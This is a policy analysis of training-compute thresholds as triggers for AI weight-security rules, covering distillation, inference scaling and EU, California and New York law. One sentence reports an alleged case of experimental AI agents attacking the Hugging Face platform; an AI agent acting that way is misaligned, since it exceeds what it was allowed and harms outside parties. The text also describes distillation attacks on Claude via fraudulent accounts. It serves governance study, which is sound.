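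Zhang and colleagues then checked whether limits fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next, usually three months later. They held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so the same compute produced more ability over time. Mathematics is probably the better guide to dangerous abilities that depend on long reasoning, which weakens the case for a fixed threshold. The checks were also restricted to amounts of compute that earlier models had covered, so they don't apply to a developer planning its largest run ever.

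None of these forecasts is about a dangerous ability. They use public benchmarks with many questions, some of which models of many sizes already answer correctly. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons are fewer and more expensive to run, and the small models that a forecast would be based on mostly fail them. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are therefore probably less accurate than the forecasts above.

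### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the best available measure for identifying models that regulators should look at more closely. They called it a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Their case for using it depends mostly on its practical advantages.

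One advantage of training compute is that it is a single number a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records, whereas benchmarks go out of date. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) is more doubtful, because companies don't necessarily track the exact compute behind a model and could claim that they had spread it across several models or wasted much of it. Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method mattered little because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their reasoning holds for a 30% error, but not for the twentyfold gap in the sparse-model example.

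Their advice to count only pretraining compute was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and partly because developers who counted it would have to measure again after every small modification. Since then, reasoning training has shown that a small amount of extra compute can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 needed less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Yet o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it also thinks for longer before answering. A compute count therefore understates the effect of reasoning training even if it includes that stage, and misses the effect entirely if it doesn't.

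The argument that compute is known early has held up much better. Heim and Koessler apply it to weight theft, saying that a developer that estimates its compute in advance can have strong cybersecurity in place for the run. The growth of reinforcement learning makes the estimate less exact, but a developer still knows roughly how much computing power it has reserved.

They also argued that outsiders can check compute. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without reading the customer's code or data. This works better when the developer rents its chips from an independent company than when it owns the data centre and keeps the records itself. Records of chip use also don't show which operations went into which model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, still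 treats verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as a challenge.

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler wanted to use it as a first filter, followed by capability tests to determine which protections a model needs. They made an exception for precautionary measures that developers can drop later if they prove unnecessary. Weight security fits this exception well, although a developer that later relaxes it can't recover the money it spent on a shielded building.

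Training compute also directly tracks one part of the danger, the financial incentive to steal a model. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, at an optimistic 2024 price for renting chips, and a thief saves roughly that much by stealing the weights instead of training the model. A compute threshold is therefore a fairly good measure of how attractive a model is to a commercial rival, but a much worse measure of how useful it is to a terrorist.

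### Hooker's case against compute

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded in a July 2024 essay that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of the essay is about small models outperforming large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

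This evidence is partly about model size, but a threshold counts operations, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more of them than a large model trained on little. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens used 7.2 × 10^23, more than twice as much. The Falcon example still holds when compute is compared. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so it used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as the small Llama that beat it. In that case, better data and methods did make up for less compute, as Hooker said.

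Hooker's second argument was that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws had been shown to hold only for loss, and policymakers need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where forecasts are least accurate. The later studies mostly support this for particular abilities, but they also show that forecasts of some benchmarks work over one or two orders of magnitude. This helps companies more than governments, because a company planning a run three or ten times larger than its last one needs only a short forecast from its own models, while a legislator who writes 10^26 into a law is making a long forecast about every company's models.

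Hooker also objected that the rules didn't define FLOP well enough, which left loopholes. This was true in 2024, and the European Commission has since answered some of her questions, including how to treat merged models and numbers stored at lower precision (every operation counts equally). But the Commission excludes some work that improves a model, such as training reward models, so a developer can shift work into the categories that don't count.

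One of Hooker's objections to compute thresholds is that they treat two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. This is a flaw when the model is a chatbot on the company's own servers, but equal treatment is correct when the concern is theft, because a determined thief can remove the safety training.

Hooker's complaint about fixed thresholds has grown stronger, but for a different reason. In 2024 no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and she worried that the limits would have no practical effect. By April 2026, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, by 3 to 60 times a year according to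 estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). A fixed threshold can therefore catch more and more ordinary models while missing a dangerous one that was trained more efficiently.

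## How a dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold

A dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold by accident or by design. The developer may be training the best model it can, with methods that have improved so much that it needs less compute than the threshold assumes. It may also choose its methods deliberately to keep its total compute under the threshold. Outsiders often can't tell which happened, because most techniques that save compute are worth using even without a threshold.

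A leading model can fall below a compute threshold even when its developer shows no sign of trying to avoid it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which would put the model below a trigger set at 10^26 FLOP.

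### Honest misses

Estimates of progress in methods differ widely, which is why the range given earlier runs from 3 to 60 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of a benchmark index, and finds that it falls about 60-fold a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has proposed an international ban on large training runs.) If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take 10^25 in about two years at the threefold rate, or in under seven months at the 60-fold rate.

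The higher figure is probably an overestimate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader pointed out that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks and that more of the test questions leak into training data over time. But even at the lower estimates, a fixed threshold would be ten times too high within about two years.

A single new method can have the same effect at once. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On hard maths and science questions, the estimate was around ten times as much, with a range from one to a hundred times. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. A developer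 that gave a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model this training would report at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model might do maths as well as one trained with 5 × 10^26. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

### The loophole estimates

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that a developer could use to stay below a legal threshold, estimates how much training compute each one saves, and proposes changes to the counting rules.

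| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix for a 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | No single figure | Count the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times | Cover every student of an above-threshold teacher, or lower the threshold to 10^25 for reused models |
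| Model expansion | Adds untrained weights to a trained model and continues training | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| More inference | Spends more compute each time the model runs | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference; more in maths and coding | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. Some of them have aged better than others.

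### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. Someone who can only send the teacher questions can train the student only on its written answers.

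The tenfold saving looks too high for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on the fact that students can be ten times smaller than their teachers, but a student that much smaller usually performs worse. In one experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. If a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, using all the compute to train the student directly worked better. Past some point, a better teacher also made a small student worse, because the student couldn't imitate it.

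Distillation mostly moves compute from the student to the teacher. A developer can still use it to get under a threshold if the rules leave out the teacher's compute, as the European Commission's guidelines do. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note by Harned, describes a company that trains a large teacher, never offers it in Europe, and sells Europeans a student that is nearly as capable. The regulator could still classify the student as high-risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

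Covering every student of an above-threshold teacher is the best of Pistillo and Villalobos's fixes, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much compute distillation saves. It would also work well as a company's security rule, with each student getting its teacher's level of protection until tests show that the student is clearly weaker.

The fix is much harder to apply when the teacher belongs to another company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says distillation gives competitors powerful abilities at "a fraction of the cost", but gives no figure for the compute saved. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and this account helps the case for them.

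Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of training data. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The student model still needs its own pretraining. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, which also uses distillation, says that developers use such data mostly as a starting point for later reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning produces the big gains in ability.

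The student loses more ability in some skills than in others. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity abilities of a Chinese model, GLM 5.1, as a counterexample. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven across abilities. A student can therefore be worse than its teacher overall and still be good at a dangerous skill. The distillation campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which hackers also need.

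Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found that distillation was widely used in the post-training of that year's frontier models, so its use alone isn't evidence that a developer is trying to avoid a compute threshold.

### More compute at inference

Someone running a finished model can let it reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repetition helps only if p is above zero and the user has some way to recognise the right answer.

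Pistillo and Villalobos took their hundredfold saving from research published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The best newer check is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a MIRI fellowship. To score 70% on a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the extra inference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, although these token counts give about 1.2. Both figures fit the older estimate, which implies 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude of training compute saved.

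The newer data support that exchange rate for a tenfold saving, but not for a hundredfold one. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher when given the same number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On some of the hardest tasks, extra inference was thus a poor substitute for training compute. However, the analysis relies on estimated training compute for most closed models and leaves out repeated sampling.

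Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, do cover repeated sampling. One of their formulas is:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is a loss that falls as the chance of success in k attempts rises, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More attempts shrink only the last term, so the limits set by the model's size and training data remain. But those limits result from the choice of formula. Roberts and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts accuracy directly, in which accuracy approaches 100% as the number of attempts increases indefinitely. They used models with under a billion parameters and fairly easy tasks, so the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla measured in real models are better evidence of a limit.

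Extra inference is most worrying for hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at cybersecurity tasks, let them submit repeatedly, and told them whether they had succeeded. *More compute, more capability*, a summary from their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that about 8% of the tasks in its main cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

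On a medical benchmark, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when the model can check its own work. An attacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works, whereas someone growing a pathogen may wait days for a result, so extra inference probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, which suggests extra inference adds most to models that are already strong.

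Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to convert inference compute into training compute has practical problems. Their worked example takes a 10^24 FLOP model and treats 10^11 operations as the normal inference compute for a request. They describe a rise to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The baseline is also too low, which is a bigger problem. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has about 91 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 operations for a single token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer would already be three orders of magnitude above the baseline.

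For weight security, the proposal also measures the wrong person's spending on inference, because a thief who has the weights decides how much to use. At RAND's 2024 price of under half a cent per thousand tokens, 50 million tokens cost less than $250, which even RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that heavy use of inference makes securing weights somewhat less important. This makes sense for a thief who wants to run thousands of copies, but much less for one who wants to break into a single company. A security trigger could assume that the thief will spend heavily and set the threshold about ten times lower for every model.

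### Fine-tuning, expansion and merging

A developer can train a model to just below the threshold and then keep training it under another name. Counting all the compute used to produce the final weights deals with this, and the European Commission already counts it this way. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to ignore small amounts of additional compute because people fine-tune models constantly. They took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest clear improvement in a model and calculated that it would require 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%.

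The calculation assumes that training can reduce the whole loss. In the earlier example, where 1.70 of the model's loss of 2.00 is irreducible, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by only 0.3%, and a 2% fall would take 2.6 times the compute. The 15% rule is too strict by that measure, but reasoning training suggests that it can also be far too lax. That training probably added less than 20% to the compute of early reasoning models, so the rule could easily have missed one of the largest jumps in ability of recent years. Choosing a different percentage would not fix this, because the effect of extra compute depends on what the developer trains the model to do.

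Model expansion matters less. The savings of 20–76% come mostly from experiments on small, old models such as BERT, and even a 76% saving reduces compute only about fourfold. General progress in methods achieves a similar reduction in about a year. A special threshold for expanded models would mainly lead to arguments about which models count as expanded.

Developers can also combine finished models. Harned describes researchers who connected six openly available models so that each received the others' answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality. This result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but the arrangement avoids any rule applied to one model at a time, because no single set of weights contains the combined ability. If all the models are open, there is nothing to protect, but a company that combines private models should protect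 them as a group. Merging, which combines several models' weights into a single model, is easier to count because the compute used to train each one can be added up.

### Splitting a run

Splitting training between two companies doesn't reduce the total compute used or the model's ability. But when the companies train the same weights in turn, the total can go unreported because the second company may not know how much compute the first one used.

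A developer could also spread a single run over many small sites that a regulator doesn't monitor. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP this way costs about three times as much as using one data centre, and that the extra cost grows sharply for larger runs. A dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient central run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the largest such run so far, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

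The developer here is hiding operations that every counting formula would include, so changing the formula would not help. Rahman recommends chip registers, whistleblower protection, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. A developer worried about theft would have little reason to spread a run over hundreds of sites, since doing so also puts copies of the weights in hundreds of places.

### Narrow models

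A model trained on specialist data can be dangerous in one field with very little compute. The main worry is biology, where models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A former US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on such data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The ratio was a policy judgment, and little public evidence shows how much compute a dangerous biological model needs.

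A narrowly specialized model can do almost nothing outside its specialty. It can't explain a procedure to a novice or write code, so its user needs expertise and a laboratory. It is most useful to someone who is already dangerous, while a general chatbot could give a little help to many more people.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that compute thresholds work at best as an initial filter, partly because they can miss smaller models with harmful abilities. A lower threshold for models trained on specialist data helps, but regulators would still have to decide how much specialist data qualifies a model for it. A developer could mix in enough ordinary text that the training data is no longer mainly biological. A rule based on the total amount of hazardous data would be harder to get around than one based on its share.

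### What a developer gives up by using less compute

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a developer who cuts training compute usually cuts capability too, so a model that stays below the threshold is less dangerous. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this for developers who use extra inference in place of training, since the best scores needed both more training and more tokens. The reply also holds when a developer trains several small models instead of one big one, or distils from a teacher no better than its own models.

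A dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold because some of the compute behind it wasn't counted, such as compute from a hidden training run or from training a strong teacher model. Even when all the compute is counted, better training methods can produce the same capability with less of it. A narrow model can also fall below the threshold by giving up general capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones.

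Even where the reply is correct, it shows only that the model is weaker than it could have been. If a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP and the largest runs use 10^27, a model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The reply was stronger when thresholds were at or above the compute used in the largest existing runs, because a developer that stayed below them was giving up abilities that no existing model had.

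### Avoiding a law and avoiding one's own rule

A developer can escape a legal duty by keeping its official compute total below the threshold, but if it protects its weights because theft would hurt it, it gains nothing by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, since the weights are just as valuable to a thief. Such a developer also knows which teacher models it used and how much compute it used for reasoning training, so it can take both into account without waiting for a regulator to change the formula. Its main problem is overlooking a dangerous model by mistake.

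The difference shrinks once a company has published its rule. A team that wants to release a model on time may then look for an interpretation of the threshold that avoids the extra work, much as it would with a law.

An owner's self-interest is also a poor guide to how well a model should be protected when most of the harm from its theft would fall on other people. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 in computing. Its owner would lose little money if someone stole it, and so has little commercial reason to pay for strong protection, however dangerous the model is.

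## Laws that tie weight security to training compute

When the theft of a model's weights would mostly harm outsiders, the developer has little reason to pay for protection, but a law can require it. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers to cover, because a company can calculate it before training starts. The laws differ more in what they require. Some make a developer tell the government how it guards its weights. Others make it publish and follow a security plan that it writes itself. A few make it meet a standard set by someone else.

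A company with weak security can meet a reporting duty by describing that security accurately, and can meet a duty to follow its own plan by promising very little in it. Only an outside standard forces the company to improve, and only if the standard is specific enough for a regulator to show that the company failed to meet it.

The main laws on the books in December 2026 are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

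| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has a duty to protect weights | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
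| The duty | Adequate cybersecurity | Publish and follow a plan | Publish and follow a detailed plan |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, plus a new office for registration |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

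### American rules that ended

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Any company developing models above that threshold, or showing an intent to do so, had to tell the federal government who held the weights, what physical and digital measures protected them, and how the company protected the training process. The order set no minimum level of protection.

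*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order contained two definitions. One described models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or escaping human control, and it took judgment to apply. The other was the compute threshold, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

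California's SB 1047 would have gone much further by requiring developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before starting to train a covered model, taking account of state hackers and other sophisticated attackers. "Reasonable" is an external standard, although a loose one. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reliably stop the most capable states, so "reasonable" can't have meant protection that would succeed against everyone.

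Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but leaves the security measures to the developer.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in its last week. The framework required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except for models weaker than the best open ones. It also set security conditions for holding such weights overseas. Because it was an export rule, it offered little protection against theft from American data centres. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

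### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold based on evidence such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. By contrast, the American order's placeholder covered general-purpose models if and only if they passed its threshold.

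Article 55 then requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its recitals, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised release as dangers, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms and servers. A developer couldn't tell from this whether it needs SL2 or SL4.

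The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

Under the Code's security chapter, a company must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The company must then put measures in place to meet the goal. An appendix lists the expected measures, including a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption of stored weights, limits on who can access the weights, and checks on staff. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose.

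The company chooses its own security goal, but the goal can't fall below a minimum close to SL3, which RAND also defines as protection against criminal groups and insiders. The company must protect against states only if it should expect them to attack, and a leading developer would find it hard to argue that they won't.

The Commission will have to decide how broadly to read "insiders" in the Code. Anthropic, the best-documented company, signed the Code, but its ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The standard may be enough if the term means ordinary employees who misuse their access, but not if it includes a determined engineer who knows the systems well.

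The Code allows a company to add security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable during its lifecycle. This makes sense because the weights become more valuable during a training run, but it also lets a company justify starting late. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by staff or outsiders. It must also describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions it takes when a model reaches them.

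The law doesn't name any security measure or any class of attacker. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could promise SL4 for every model or only passwords and a locked door, and it would have to keep whichever promise it made.

There are decent arguments for this approach. A list of measures in a statute would soon be out of date, as RAND's list for SL1 already is, and legislatures are poorly suited to designing data centres. The law also makes it illegal for a company to mislead the public about whether it is following its framework, so breaking a security commitment can bring legal as well as reputational consequences.

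The law rewards vague plans, because specific promises are the easiest to break. A company that says it limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second can be caught allowing two, but a company that promises only "robust controls" would be fairly hard to catch breaking its promise. The law also lets a company weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders will find it hard to check even a specific plan, because a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Some redaction is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. The company must explain in general terms what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

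#### Which models and companies count

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so it covers a model even if only the later training takes it past 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would instead have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

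California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP generating private training text and 9 × 10^25 FLOP training on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the European method but 9 × 10^25 on the most natural reading of SB 53, which puts the model just below the law's threshold.

It is also unclear whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's very large open model. The compute total for that model includes the original training run, which suggests that the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the small company hasn't, so it probably doesn't qualify. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer on this case. They treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if its changes used more than a third of the original compute.

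The duty to protect weights applies only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The test is meant to spare small companies, but revenue is a bad measure of how dangerous a model is or how much a company can spend. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could easily train a frontier model. It would have only lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report when it releases the model and reporting serious incidents.

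#### Theft without injury

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell the state unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

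This is the weakest part of the law for weight security. Reporting a theft quickly matters because it may give others time to prepare before anyone uses the model to cause harm. The state attorney general can still sue if the theft happened because the company ignored its own plan, but someone has to find out first. SB 53's whistleblower protection helps a little by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against risk staff who report violations.

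The largest fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of a frontier training run and presumably of moving from SL3 to SL4. A company that cared only about money might reasonably decide to pay it, though a public lawsuit would also hurt its reputation.

General laws can still apply to AI developers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, neither of which has a compute threshold. The incident didn't involve stolen weights, but the same laws might apply to a company that made false claims about its weight security.

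### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's definitions, including the compute threshold, the counting rule and the revenue test. Its duty on unreleased weights is nearly word for word the same as California's, but New York requires the company to describe its practices "in detail", which gives the state a stronger case against a company whose plan is vague.

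New York also gives developers less time to report incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. But New York also copied California's definition of an incident, so its clause on weights doesn't cover a theft that injures nobody either.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the requirement is not a licence to train. Failing to file the statement costs $1,000 a day.

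The office's power to write rules may matter more. The office can add reporting requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original act would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety and security protocol. The amended version doesn't guarantee anyone in government access to the full plan, but the office could try to restore some of this access through its rules.

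The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, whose main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An audit would help with the plans that California and New York require, because someone outside the company could compare its promises with its actual systems.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 discussing whether to replace the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes in its contents list a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software.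 The report would be useful, but it wouldn't require developers to protect anything.

The same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Like the state laws, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering the cybersecurity of their weights. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write within 180 days.

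The minimum requirements could be the bill's most important difference from the state laws, because the Under Secretary would set them rather than the company. The Under Secretary could specify which attackers a company has to stop, or leave almost everything unspecified. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The bill also fixes the two weakest points in SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to weights, and the official summary mentions no requirement that anyone be injured. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have to protect its weights under the federal bill but not under California's law. The reverse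 would be true for a company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in AI spending.

That second company would lose its duty if the federal rule replaced California's. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. Whether weights would be better protected depends mostly on how strict the federal minimum is.

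The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of September. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. For now, the state laws remain the main American rules on weight security that use a compute threshold.

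### Models that are still in training

In the earlier example, a developer approves a run on 1 October 2026 and starts pretraining on 4 January 2027. Suppose the developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has more than $500 million in revenue, and intends to sell the model in Europe and America.

The European Commission would learn about the model first. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, though the notice doesn't protect anything by itself. If the developer knows this when it approves the run, the notice is due by 15 October, more than eleven weeks before the weights exist.

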